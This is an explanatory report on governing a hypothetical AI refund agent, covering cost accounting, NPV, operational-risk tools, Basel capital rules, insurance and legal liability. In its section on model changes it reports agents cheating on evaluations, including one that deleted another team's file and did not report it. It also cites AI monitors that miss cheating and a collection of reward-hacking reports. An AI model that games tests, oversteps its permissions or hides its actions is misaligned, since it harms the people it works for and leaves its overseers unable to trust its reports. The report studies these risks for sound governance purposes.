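Once the refund agent is live, the fees the company pays for handling customers' cases are an operating cost. The law firm Troutman warns in *AI Token Costs and MD&A Disclosure* (2026) that such fees can be volatile and hard to predict. If they become large enough to matter to investors, a US public company may have to discuss them in its quarterly and annual reports.

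### Whether the rules discourage monitoring

The case against the rules rests on a real difference in how they treat spending on building and monitoring. If the retailer spends an extra dollar on building the agent and capitalises it over four years, a full year's profit falls by 25 cents, whereas a dollar spent on monitoring reduces that year's profit by the whole dollar. The difference is greater for a manager whose bonus depends on EBITDA, a measure of earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. Capitalised build costs never reduce EBITDA, but the $0.6m for maintenance and monitoring reduces it every year, so a manager about to miss a target has a reason to cut the monitoring.

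In *Accounting for Internal-Use Software Under ASU 2025-06*, accountants Prince and Orrell (2026) advise software companies to consider how changes in capitalisation will affect EBITDA and bonuses. They give no data on whether managers cut maintenance or monitoring as a result.

There are good reasons to doubt that the rules cause most of the harm. NPV uses cash flows, so apart from any effect on tax, it is the same whether accountants capitalise a cost or expense it. ASC 350-40 does not require the retailer to leave $0.6m a year out of its business case. Companies also expense the usage fees of live agents, and the surveys suggest that they spend more on these fees than they planned. Many of the overruns were presumably accidental, so this is imperfect evidence, but managers do not seem to avoid every cost that reduces this year's profit. Where bonuses depend on short-term earnings, the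 rules probably somewhat increase an existing temptation to avoid such costs. A company can address that by changing the bonus scheme or protecting the monitoring budget.

The rules may do more to discourage managers from stopping a system. KPMG explains that when a company stops using software, it has to account for the asset as abandoned. If the retailer shut down its agent after one year, it would have to write off the remaining $1.5m of the build cost. That money is already spent, so it should not affect the decision. But the manager has to explain a $1.5m loss only if they stop the agent.

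Accountants also have to decide when a cost becomes an asset and how fast the asset loses value, while the people who govern the agent have to decide who watches it and who may stop it. These tasks are easy to confuse because they can use the same paperwork. Prince and Orrell, for example, list approvals by investment committees and boards as evidence that management has committed to funding a project. Capitalisation ends at roughly the time of launch, but oversight doesn't have to. KPMG says companies should generally reassess the useful life of such software at least every reporting period, so a retailer that reviewed its agent only once would be checking the agent less often than its accountants checked the software's useful life.

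### The case for treating agents as investments

EY argues that companies should govern spending on agents as a growth investment. It recommends putting one executive in charge of what agents cost and produce, including full running costs in the business case, and having a measure of value for every agent from its first day. EY says a company should not approve, expand or renew an agent without such a measure. It also wants spending ceilings, limits on the number of calls an agent can make, and automatic shutoffs in place before a company expands its use of agents. EY sells advice on all this, but its position is much more careful than a one-time approval, because each renewal requires a new decision.

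However, EY's controls respond mainly to spending, and a systemic fault in the refund agent would not increase its AI bill. A measure of value would help only if it counted correct decisions and not just closed cases. EY accepts that investment analysis has limits, because some failures, such as an agent deleting a core database, are too catastrophic to price. It says companies must prevent these failures with hard technical limits and human approval for irreversible actions.

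Capital budgeting also requires a company to compare the agent with its alternatives, which a risk assessment alone does not. Suppose the retailer could use fixed rules to settle the 300,000 simplest refund cases, saving the same $3 on each. The rules would cost $0.5m to build and $0.5m a year for running, upkeep and errors (these figures are also invented). They would save $0.4m a year after those annual costs, for an NPV of +$0.77m. The agent saves far more labour, but its NPV is −$0.10m once all its costs are included. A risk team could spend years making the agent safer without anyone noticing that the retailer would have been better off with the rules.

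A good appraisal can also include the option to abandon, which is the right to stop a project early and avoid its remaining costs. Suppose the retailer thinks the agent is equally likely to save $4 or $2 a case. The average is still $3, so if the retailer commits to four years, the NPV is still −$0.10m. With all costs included, the agent makes $1.6m a year if the saving is $4 and loses $0.4m a year if it is $2. Suppose also that the retailer learns the true saving during the first year and can stop at the end of that year at no extra cost. In the bad case it avoids three years of losses, which raises the NPV of the whole project to +$0.35m. The right to stop is therefore worth about $0.45m, enough to change the decision.

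But the retailer has this option only if someone measures the saving, someone has the authority to stop the agent, and other people or systems can take over the refunds. If the retailer has dismissed its refund clerks and would need six months to replace them, the option may be worth very little. A business case that includes the option overstates the agent's value if the company makes no arrangements to use it.

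NPV is also useful after launch. The retailer has already spent the $2.0m by then, so it should compare only future savings with future costs. The agent may be well worth keeping even if it was not quite worth building, because it still yields a net $0.6m a year. If its error rate rose from 0.2% to 0.6%, routine errors would cost $0.9m a year and that surplus would disappear. The retailer would then have a financial reason to repair or retire the agent, but would know this only if it had kept measuring errors and repeated the calculation.

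Most of the problem therefore comes from applying the method only once and leaving out important costs. Repeating it would not be enough, though, because a 24-day systemic fault could begin and end between quarterly reviews.

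## Do operational-risk methods work for AI systems?

Operational-risk teams have tools for catching faults that a quarterly review would miss. Banks developed most of them to deal with fraud, clerical mistakes and computer failures. The tools work well for the refund agent's routine errors, which are frequent enough to count, but less well for systemic faults, because no company has seen enough of those to know how often they happen.

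### The standard tools, applied to the refund agent

An inventory is a list of the AI systems a company runs. The entry for the refund agent would give its owner, its supplier, its model version, the number of cases it handles and the actions it can take, such as paying refunds of up to $500. It should also list every other system that uses the same model, because those systems may fail together.

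An inventory of AI systems is harder to keep up to date than to write. *Governing AI execution as institutional infrastructure* (2026), a sponsored article about a roundtable that Risk.net held with Cisco, describes how a tool can begin as research support, become part of regular work and end up shaping decisions. Participants wanted inventories that detect such changes as they happen, and stricter requirements for systems that deal with customers or carry out actions than for low-risk office tools. Cisco has a commercial interest here because it sells security products for AI, but an inventory that staff update once a year will miss a change in a tool's role until the next update.

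In a risk and control self-assessment, the people who run an activity list what could go wrong, name the controls, and rate each risk with and without them. Suppose customer service writes that the agent could misread the end of the return period. The $500 cap on each refund would hardly help, because the average wrong case costs only $150. A cap on the total paid in a day would limit wrong payments but wouldn't help customers whom the agent wrongly refuses. Tracing one fault through the controls like this is more useful than colour-coding forty risks, and Knight Capital's assessors never did it for a malfunction of the router.

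Key risk indicators are measurements that should change as a risk grows, each with a threshold that triggers an agreed action. Suppose 70% of cases normally end in a refund (an invented figure, like the others for this agent). With about 2,740 cases a day, chance alone will rarely move the daily share by more than three percentage points. A fault that reversed every decision would cut the share to 30%, and an alarm set at 65% would go off on the first day. But if half the cases normally ended in a refund, the same fault would not change the share, so this indicator would not detect it. The retailer therefore needs several indicators, such as complaints about refusals, the average refund, and how often staff overturn the agent's decisions when they recheck a sample.

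A second AI model can also check the first one's decisions, but it may miss some bad ones. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used an automated monitor to find cheating by AI models in its tests, and it treats the results as lower bounds for this reason. If the retailer's monitor finds no bad refunds in a week, there may still have been some.

Loss-event records show what went wrong and what it cost. The Basel Committee's *Standardised approach* requires banks to record when an event began, when they discovered it and when the loss reached their accounts, along with any money recovered and the cause. The time between the first two dates is the time to detect. A company running agents should also record the model version in use and the date the harm stopped, so that it can calculate the total time from the start of the event to the end of the harm.

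Other parts of the rules suit agents badly. Banks may leave out events that cost less than €20,000, and a wrong refund costs $150. If the retailer applied that threshold to each error, its records would omit all 2,000 of the agent's routine errors, which together cost $300,000 a year. The retailer should record them as a monthly total. The Committee's loss categories also split up AI failures. "Model errors" come under product flaws, "model / system misoperation" under transaction processing, and software failures under business disruption. The Committee suggests that banks could flag climate-related losses so they can find them later, and a flag for AI would work equally well.

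Scenario analysis deals with events that the company has not yet suffered. People who know the work describe a severe but plausible event, then estimate its cost and likelihood. If the refund agent got every case wrong, the company would lose about $411,000 a day. Such a fault would cost about $0.8m over two days, $10m over 24 and almost $25m over 60. During a Christmas rush with twice the usual number of cases, 24 days would cost about $20m. The participants can estimate the duration quite well, because they know who works at weekends and how long complaints take to reach a manager, but their estimate of the likelihood will be closer to a guess.

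### Modelling frequency and severity

A frequency-and-severity model combines the number of loss events in a year with the size of each one:

L = X₁ + X₂ + … + X_N

Here L is the total loss for the year, N is the number of events and each X is the cost of one event. Both N and the costs vary from year to year. If the number of events does not affect their costs, the expected annual loss is the average number of events multiplied by the average cost.

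The model works very well for routine errors. The refund agent's routine losses of $300,000 a year would typically vary by only about $7,000 by chance, so a retailer that saw these losses rise to $400,000 could be confident that something had changed.

Loss estimates are much less stable for systemic faults. Risk managers often calculate the loss that a company should exceed in only one year in 20. If a $10m fault has a 4% chance of occurring each year, that figure is $0.3m, because the fault is expected less than once in 20 years. If the chance is 6%, the figure is $10.3m. The retailer has no evidence that could distinguish 4% from 6%, so it should instead decide whether it could bear a $10m loss.

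Public data helps only a little. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents from sites such as GitHub and Hacker News. About 79% describe negligible or minor harm, 17.1% significant harm and 3.4% severe harm. This fits the usual pattern of operational losses, with many small events and a few very large ones. But the reports are unverified, an AI classifier labelled them, and people are more likely to post about an agent that deleted their work than one that wasted ten minutes. Like Cyera's list of cases, the reports also do not show how often incidents occur.

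### How Basel III sets capital for operational risk

Banks must fund themselves partly with capital, mainly shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors suffer. Large banks once used their own models to decide how much they needed for operational risk. The Basel Committee has since removed that option, and its current standard uses a formula:

Capital = BIC × ILM

BIC, the business indicator component, depends on the bank's size. The bank first calculates a business indicator from its interest, fees, trading results and similar items in its accounts. BIC is 12% of the first €1bn of that indicator, 15% of the part between €1bn and €30bn, and 18% of the rest. ILM, the internal loss multiplier, adjusts the result for past losses:

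ILM = ln(e − 1 + (LC ÷ BIC)^0.8)

The loss component (LC) is 15 times the bank's average annual operational losses over the past ten years. When LC equals BIC, the multiplier is 1.

A hypothetical bank with a business indicator of €2bn and average losses of €18m a year has a business indicator component and a loss component of €270m each, so it needs €270m of capital. If better controls on its AI agents cut its average annual losses by €1m, ten years later its loss component is €255m, its internal loss multiplier is about 0.98, and it needs about €265.5m of capital. If capital costs the bank 10% a year, the €4.5m reduction saves it about €450,000 a year. This saving takes ten years to arrive in full, and it is less than half of the €1m a year the bank saves by avoiding the losses.

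Controls that prevent a fault a bank has never had do not reduce its capital requirement. Two banks with the same accounts and loss history would need the same capital, even if one had a 5% yearly chance of a serious AI fault and the other had a 1% chance. If a new agent helped either bank earn more fees, that bank's requirement could rise, however well it ran the agent.

Many banks do not get even the small benefit in the example. The Basel Committee normally leaves loss history out of the calculation for banks with an indicator of €1bn or less, and lets national supervisors set the multiplier to 1 for all banks. According to ORX's *Basel III SMA implementation tracker*, the EU and Australia have left loss history out, and the UK will do so when its rules take effect in January 2027. Canada, Switzerland and Singapore include it. A US proposal of March 2026 would set a separate operational-risk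 requirement for the largest banks, based on the business indicator component alone (Haas, Aguggia and colleagues, 2026, *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose New Rules to Reduce Regulatory Capital Requirements*). The rules were not final on 1 December, though a senior Federal Reserve official expected them shortly (EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*).

The UK's reasons are directly relevant to AI. ORX reports that the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, considers rare and very large losses poor predictors of other such losses, and thinks past losses become less informative as a bank's business changes. It prefers to address large past losses through requirements for individual banks, so a British bank with bad controls could still face a higher charge. If supervisors with years of loss data from many banks doubt how well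 the data predict future losses, a retailer with two years of refund records should be very cautious about making predictions from them.

The retailer does not have to hold capital under these rules. Its reason for controlling the agent is the loss itself.

### What a clean record proves

An agent with a 5% chance of a systemic fault each year has an 81% chance (0.95⁴) of completing four years without one. If the annual chance of a fault is 1%, the chance of four clean years is 96%, and if it is 20%, the chance is still 41%.

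Suppose the retailer initially thinks its agent's yearly risk is equally likely to be 5% or 20%. After four years without an incident, the probability that the risk is 5% rises from 50% to about 67%. The record is some evidence of the lower risk, but there is still about a one-in-three chance that the yearly risk is 20%.

The retailer would need 59 clean years to rule out a yearly risk above 5% with the usual 95% confidence. Running 20 agents for three years gives 60 agent-years, but these count as 60 years of evidence only if the agents fail independently. If the agents all use one model and can fail only through a fault in it, three clean years count as just three years of evidence. With a yearly risk of 5%, the retailer would still see three clean years 86% of the time.

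Shared faults also change how much the retailer can lose in a year. Suppose it runs 20 agents, each with a 5% chance per year of a fault that costs $10m.

| 20 agents in one year (all figures invented) | Independent faults | One shared fault |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected number of failures | 1 | 1 |
| Expected loss | $10m | $10m |
| Chance of no failures | 36% | 95% |
| Chance of five or more failures | 0.3% | 5% |
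| Chance that all 20 fail | Practically zero | 5% |
| Loss if all 20 fail | $200m | $200m |

Each year, the shared model has a one-in-20 chance of causing a $200m loss, which might bankrupt the company. A finance team would miss this difference if it compared only the expected losses, which are the same in both columns. If it looked only at the track record, it would probably prefer the shared model, because 95% of years pass without a failure.

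Real groups of agents fall in between. If half of each agent's risk comes from a shared fault and half from faults of its own, the chance of five or more failures is about 2.5%, still nearly ten times the chance with independent faults. Using several suppliers should reduce the shared risk, but models from different suppliers tend to make some of the same mistakes. Agents can also share faults that don't come from their models. For example, twenty agents that read the same badly worded refund policy may all misapply it.

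### When the supplier changes the model

These calculations all assume that the yearly risk stays the same. If the supplier replaces the model every six months, four years of records cover eight models. At a 5% yearly risk, each model would have a 97.5% chance of running for six months without an incident, so the retailer learns almost nothing about any one of them.

Tests show how much models can differ. The AI safety company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating means fooling whatever scores the task, crossing a forbidden boundary or reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was using,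 then finished without reporting this.

Among the 20 models, the cheating rate ranged from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Rates also differed among models from the same supplier. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, while Google's Gemini 4 models ranged from 8.0% to 19.5%. The estimates are rough. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Faisal notes that Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, although it pays for the public ones itself.

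These rates do not predict how many refunds an agent will get wrong, because the scenarios give agents opportunities to cheat and most refund cases probably offer few. But the rates differ so much between models that a company cannot assume one model's record applies to another, even a better one. A retailer that moved from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 might keep paying for checks on a problem that had become much rarer, while missing a new one.

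Some of the old record remains useful, because the tricks that dishonest customers use, the ambiguities in the refund policy and the time staff take to notice a problem do not depend much on the model. The error rate does depend on it, so the retailer should record error rates separately for each version and run a fixed set of past cases through a new version before switching. If the supplier gives no notice of changes, daily indicators may be the first sign of one.

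### Objections to the methods

Critics often say that risk management turns into box-ticking, where staff fill in the assessment, a committee approves it and the agent carries on as before. This happens, and Knight Capital's assessment came close to it. The roundtable participants in *Governing AI execution as institutional infrastructure* said that policies and committee reviews do not control an agent at the moment it retrieves data or uses a tool, so firms also need controls inside the workflow, such as access limits and logs.

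A company can test whether its controls work in practice. The retailer could send the agent some false claims without telling the monitoring staff, then measure how many the agent pays and how long anyone takes to notice. It could also check whether each indicator has ever led anyone to act. If an indicator never has, either its threshold is wrong or it is not worth collecting.

Loss records and frequency models are largely unable to deal with harms that have never happened, because they are built on past losses. Scenario analysis helps, but people tend to imagine events like those they have read about. Limiting what an AI agent can do is more reliable, because nobody has to predict the cause of the harm. For example, if a retailer's agent issues refunds, a daily cap on their total would restrict wrong payments whether they came from a misread date, fraud or something nobody had thought of.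 The cap would not stop the agent from revealing customers' addresses, so the retailer would also need to limit the data the agent can see. Operational-risk methods have little to offer for harms that no such limit can contain, and the company may do better not to give the agent tasks that could cause them.

Controls can also cost more than they save. For example, if a systemic fault has a 5% yearly risk, a control that cuts its cost from $10m to $5m saves an average of $0.25m a year, which is less than the control's own cost if that is $0.4m a year. The retailer might still want the control if a $10m loss would threaten the business, but it should then treat the extra $0.15m a year as the price of avoiding a disaster. Delaying deployment also costs money. The refund agent yields $0.6m a year after all its costs, so each month it waits for approval costs $50,000. A company that treats an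 AI tool for drafting internal meeting notes the same as an agent that pays customers will either waste money controlling the tool or leave the agent with too little control.

### Would people make fewer mistakes?

A risk assessment that lists only an AI agent's failures leaves out the errors the agent prevents. Some participants at the Risk.net roundtable argued that AI may reduce risk compared with existing human error. The article gives no data for this, but the argument is reasonable, and a company can test it on its own work.

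The fairest test would assign cases at random to clerks or to the agent during the same weeks. Reviewers who did not know who had decided each case would then judge whether the decision was right and what any mistake cost. Without random assignment, the clerks would look worse than they are, because companies tend to give agents the easy cases. The reviewers should check refusals as well as payments. The retailer has to run the test while it still employs enough clerks.

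Suppose clerks get 0.5% of cases wrong and the agent 0.2%. The retailer would need about 6,000 cases in each group, or little more than four days' work in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a conventional statistical test. At $150 a mistake, errors in a million cases would cost $750,000 if clerks handled them and $300,000 if the agent did.

But the agent also has an expected systemic loss of $0.5m a year, which brings its total to $0.8m. On these figures the clerks have a slightly lower expected loss, even though they make more than twice as many routine mistakes. If the clerks had no systemic faults, their error rate would have to exceed about 0.53% for the agent to have the lower expected loss. But clerks have systemic faults too. A badly written memo can lead a whole department to refuse valid claims for weeks.

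A short trial would almost certainly miss faults of this kind in both groups. The retailer would have to estimate them from scenarios and the department's history, using the same definition of a fault for people and the agent. General claims that AI is safer than people are usually based only on routine error rates.

### Insurance

A company that cannot comfortably bear a large loss can pay an insurer to take part of it. Suppose, again with invented terms, that an insurer offers the retailer cover for systemic faults at $0.4m a year. The retailer pays the first $1m of any loss (the excess), and the insurer pays at most $5m of the rest. After a $10m fault, the insurer would pay $5m and the retailer would bear the other $5m. The expected payout is $0.25m a year, so the policy costs the retailer an average of $0.15m a year more than it returns, but it makes the worst year less damaging. It does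 not cover routine errors, because each one costs far less than the excess.

Companies cannot assume that their existing insurance covers AI. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion for policies that cover directors and professional errors. Such exclusions matter most when an AI system harms someone else, for example by falsely accusing a customer. Even without an exclusion, a general liability policy would probably not reimburse the retailer for refunds it paid by mistake, because these policies mostly cover injury, property damage and a few other harms to third parties.

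Some insurers do cover AI risks. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering cover, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for claims that arise when an AI system performs worse than expected. Armilla assesses the system first, which gives it a standard for judging later performance. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American startup, links insurance for AI agents to an audit against its own standard, AIUC-1.

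An insurer will probably ask the retailer what the agent can do, which model it uses, how often it has gone wrong and how quickly staff can stop it. An inventory, loss records and test results would answer most of those questions. The retailer should also ask whether the cover continues when the supplier updates the model. If cover is suspended until someone has assessed the new version, the retailer could be uninsured when its old records are least reliable as a guide to the agent's behaviour.

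Insurers face the shared-fault problem on a larger scale. An insurer usually relies on its customers having bad years at different times, but a thousand companies that rent the same model could all make a claim after one faulty update. This gives insurers a good reason to set low limits or exclude AI, and is likely to keep cover for the largest losses scarce or expensive.

Insurance can also distort a company's own records. The Basel Committee requires banks to be able to identify the gross loss and the insurer's payment separately, and to deduct the payment only after receiving it. If the retailer recorded only its net loss, a $10m loss would appear as $5m, and the staff deciding how much to spend on controls would underestimate the damage the agent can do.

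## Who answers for what the system does?

Insurance can repay part of a loss, but someone still has to explain the loss inside the company, compensate anyone it hurt and keep it from happening again. Suppose the supplier of the model behind the hypothetical refund agent releases an update, and the agent starts refusing valid claims for broken parcels. The head of customer service, as system owner, has to explain the refusals to senior management, and the retailer owes the customers their money. But the supplier could have given notice of the update, and the IT department could have tested it on past cases first, so they had more power than the owner to prevent the harm.

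A company can easily settle one of these matters and think it has settled them all. It might name an owner without compensating a customer, or compensate the customer without giving anyone the power to test the next update.

### Ownership, authority and identity

A system owner can be answerable for what an agent does without being at fault, but the owner must know what the agent may do, be able to find out what it did, and have the power to change or stop it. The retailer should therefore put the agent's authority in writing, as companies do when they give a manager a spending limit. For the refund agent, the document might allow refunds of up to $500 on orders up to 30 days old, require a member of staff to handle anything larger, and rule out promises of compensation. The owner should sign it, and it should have an expiry date so that somebody has to review it.

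*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how Anthropic gave its model Claude wide discretion over money by having it run a small office vending machine. Employees talked it into steep discounts, and it repeatedly sold metal cubes below cost. A later version did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the Wall Street Journal the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. Customers will also try to talk a refund agent into paying, so the payment system has to enforce the written limits.

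The agent also needs its own login. Elsayed and Jones (2026), in *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, interviewed ten AI governance practitioners and other experts, and report that agents usually run with the access rights of whoever created them. One interviewee, who works in healthcare, warned that if an employee who is allowed to see patient records builds an agent and shares it with a colleague who isn't, the colleague can reach the records through the agent. At the retailer, if an engineer set up the refund agent under her own login, the payment log would list her as the person who paid every refund, and the agent could open any file she could. When she left, the IT department would have to either close her account, which would stop the agent, or keep a former employee's account active.

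The consultancy Bain recommends giving each agent its own credentials and the fewest permissions its task requires, for a limited time. But Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) point out in *Who Governs the Machine?* that a series of individually authorised steps can produce a result that nobody approved. For example, an agent that may change a delivery address and replace a broken item can send a new laptop to a thief. They also warn that companies rarely decide who answers for work that one agent hands to another. A sensible default is that an agent cannot pass on more authority than it has, and that its owner still answers for the result.

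### Tracing one wrong refund

Suppose the agent refunds $150 for a kettle that a customer bought 47 days earlier, although the retailer accepts returns for only 30 days. A reviewer finds the refund in a weekly sample and traces what led to it.

| Record (all details invented) | What the reviewer finds | Who answers for it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Payment log | $150, paid under the agent's own login | The system owner |
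| Authority document | Permission to pay up to $500 on orders within the return period | Head of customer service, who signed it in January |
| Case file | The agent applied an extended return period meant for Christmas orders | The system owner |
| Policy history | New wording last week, with no end date for the extension | The policy manager |
| Test log | Nobody ran past cases after the wording changed | The IT manager |

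The head of customer service authorised a whole class of refunds in January, and no one approved this one individually. When a reviewer traces an agent's action to a person's authorisation, they usually find a standing permission like this. The reviewer identifies the owner quickly but has to keep investigating, because the cause was a missing date, which nobody had tested for. The owner should then look for every refund on an old order since the wording changed, as the kettle is unlikely to be the only case.

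All these records come from systems outside the model. The reviewer should not rely on the agent's own account of why it paid. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, a legal study from Queen Mary University of London (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026), notes that such an account need not be true. Executives seem to want independent records. Elsayed and Jones, who work at Credo AI, a company that sells AI governance software, surveyed 370 executives involved in AI governance decisions and found that 76.1% rated transparent audit trails as critical or highly critical. The survey measured what executives want rather than what their companies have.

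### Is it fair to hold one person responsible?

In *Governing AI execution as institutional infrastructure*, participants in a Risk.net roundtable warned that companies that force accountability onto a single owner often choose the people least able to control the outcome. The head of customer service, for example, did not build the model, cannot see how it reaches its decisions and may not hear about the supplier's updates.

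The anthropologist Madeleine Elish named this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. Elish argues that in a highly automated system, the nearest human operator can end up absorbing the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots lost control. The pilots made mistakes, but years of automated flight had given them little practice in flying by hand at high altitude.

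At the retailer, a clerk may be more exposed to blame than the owner. If the agent refers 10% of its 2,740 daily cases to one clerk for approval, the clerk has about a minute and a half for each in a seven-hour day, and will probably start approving them without much thought. When a bad refund gets through, the log will show that the clerk approved it, although managers chose the workload.

This justifies giving owners more power, but not leaving the system without an owner. The retailer can ask whether the head of customer service can lower the agent's limits, delay a model update, get money for monitoring and halt the agent without waiting for permission. If she cannot, the retailer has appointed a scapegoat, and should either give her those powers or choose someone who has them. An agent that works across fraud checks, stock and customer messages may need the chief operating officer as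 its owner, because no head of department controls all three.

The roundtable participants also suggested separate responsibilities for the people who build an AI process, the people who own it, the risk function and the technology teams. This works well if each person answers for the decisions they make. The policy manager can answer for the wording of the refund policy, and the IT manager for access rights and tests. Making a committee jointly answerable for everything works badly, because each member can reasonably expect another to notice the problem. In the kettle case, the policy manager may have assumed that IT tested every change, while IT may have assumed that new wording was not a software change. The retailer still needs one owner above the named contributors to find such gaps and to act when they disagree.

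### Personal accountability in financial services

Financial regulators have had to decide how far one executive should answer for a large organisation's failures. The UK's Senior Managers Regime requires each senior manager at a bank or other regulated firm to have a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in that manager's area, the regulator can penalise the manager personally, but only if it shows that they failed to take the steps a person in their position could reasonably have taken. Australia's Financial Accountability Regime, which has covered banks since March 2024 and insurers and pension funds since March 2025, also requires executives to take reasonable steps. Executives who share a responsibility answer for it jointly, and a firm must cut the bonus of any executive who fails in their duties. Neither regime covers a retailer, and both are separate from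 directors' duties under company law.

A British case from before AI agents illustrates what reasonable steps can involve. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer platform, built and run by a sister company, and many customers could not use their accounts properly for weeks. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620 for failing to make sure that TSB properly checked whether its supplier was ready. Abarca had not caused the technical faults, but he could have demanded better evidence from the supplier, so it is hard to describe him as a moral crumple zone.

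An AI agent makes the reasonable-steps test harder to apply. Reed and colleagues argue that regulation assumes people can foresee and control the risks of an activity, and that autonomous AI weakens both abilities. They quote the Mills Review, a 2026 study for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, which warns that the regulator may struggle to identify a person responsible for what AI systems decide. A regulator could still expect an executive to set limits, test updates, fund monitoring and act on warnings, none of which requires predicting a particular mistake. The test is also worth copying in companies that no financial regulator supervises. It lets the retailer hold the head of customer service responsible for ignoring an alarm without punishing her for every bad refund.

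### What the company owes outsiders

A customer with a valid claim cares little how the retailer divides the blame. The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), which British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. That day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight and asked its chatbot about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a passenger who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied within days. Air Canada refused, although an employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

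Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, wrote that the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called this suggestion remarkable. The quoted words are Rivers's paraphrase, though many later accounts attribute them to the airline.

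Rivers found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. The airline owed its customer a duty of care but had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The customer reasonably relied on its misleading answer and lost money as a result. Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. He ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02: C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees. If the chatbot had misled 10,000 passengers in the same way, damages alone would have come to about C$6.5m.

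The decision is famous but has limited legal authority. Rulings from a small-claims tribunal do not bind other courts, and Air Canada defended itself poorly. It did not explain how the chatbot worked, and it relied on contract terms without producing them. Rivers also based liability on a lack of reasonable care, so a company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have had a better defence. Such care would often not excuse a retailer that wrongly refused a refund, because in most countries a customer whose goods arrive broken has rights under the sales contract or consumer law, however carefully the seller chose its software.

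The Regional Court of Munich took a similar view of a much larger company on 9 June 2026, when it held Google directly liable for AI search summaries that falsely linked two publishers to scams and subscription traps (Heaton, *You can't blame the AI*, 2026). Google argued that users know AI can be wrong and can check the sources. The court rejected this and treated the summaries as Google's own statements, calling them "above all an expression of Google's business activities" (Schneier, *AI and Liability*, 2026). Google both built and deployed the system, so the case does not show how a court would divide responsibility between a retailer and its supplier.

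Both cases were about what an AI system told people. An agent can also make commitments that a customer may be able to hold the company to. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, an agent's promise can bind a company if the company's own conduct led a reasonable customer to rely on it. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* applies this to customer service chatbots, which carry the company's brand and have an official role. If the refund agent promises a customer $800, its written limit of $500 may be no defence, because the customer has never seen it. The UN's Model Law on Automated Contracting, which has no force in a country until that country adopts it, takes a similar approach. As Reed and colleagues describe it, a company is responsible for what its automated system agrees to unless the other party knew, or should have realised, that the system was acting in an unintended way.

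A customer's permission may not be enough either. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an agent that can shop for its users. Amazon complained that the agent logged in to customers' accounts and made purchases while disguised as an ordinary browser. By March 2026 Amazon had won a court order against such purchases on its site. A company whose agent uses other businesses' websites has to consider what those businesses allow as well as what its own customers want.

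### California's AB 316

Since 1 January 2026, a California law known as AB 316 has barred defendants in civil cases from arguing that their AI caused harm autonomously. The rule, in section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, applies to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused the harm. It would cover both the retailer and its supplier.

The law is narrower than it sounds. When the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed the bill in *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), it knew of no defendant who had won with this argument. Reed and colleagues report that the Dutch tax authority tried a similar one after its scoring system marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. The authority argued that no human had personally decided to discriminate, but the Dutch data protection regulator dismissed the argument. In California, the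 trade group TechNet and the state's Chamber of Commerce objected that the bill might stop defendants from presenting any evidence about how an AI system behaved. The enacted law meets that objection by letting defendants present evidence about causation, whether anyone could have foreseen the harm, and the fault of others. Claimants still have to prove their case.

So if the refund agent caused someone a financial loss after a model update, the retailer could tell a California court that the supplier was partly to blame or that nobody could have foreseen the fault, but it could not use the agent's independence as a defence. It is unsettled how far arguing that a fault was unforeseeable will protect companies. Donald Hawthorne, a lawyer at Carter Ledyard, asks in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* whether negligence is an adequate basis for claims if reasonable care cannot eliminate the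 risk of harm. In June 2026, PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* still called the question of who is liable to consumers "wide open".

This uncertainty can tempt companies to avoid monitoring their systems. Reed and colleagues note that a company with little monitoring can plausibly claim ignorance, while one that monitors closely creates evidence that it knew of a fault and had to act. Avoiding monitoring is still a poor strategy. Air Canada lost its chatbot case after offering no evidence that it had taken care, whereas a retailer with test results and a record of prompt repairs at least has evidence to show a court. The worst position is to have recorded the fault and left the agent running, so a company that improves its monitoring also has to make sure that someone acts on the results.

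### What supplier contracts shift

A contract between the retailer and its AI supplier determines which of them ultimately pays. The customer can usually still claim against the retailer, and the two companies can settle the cost between themselves afterwards.

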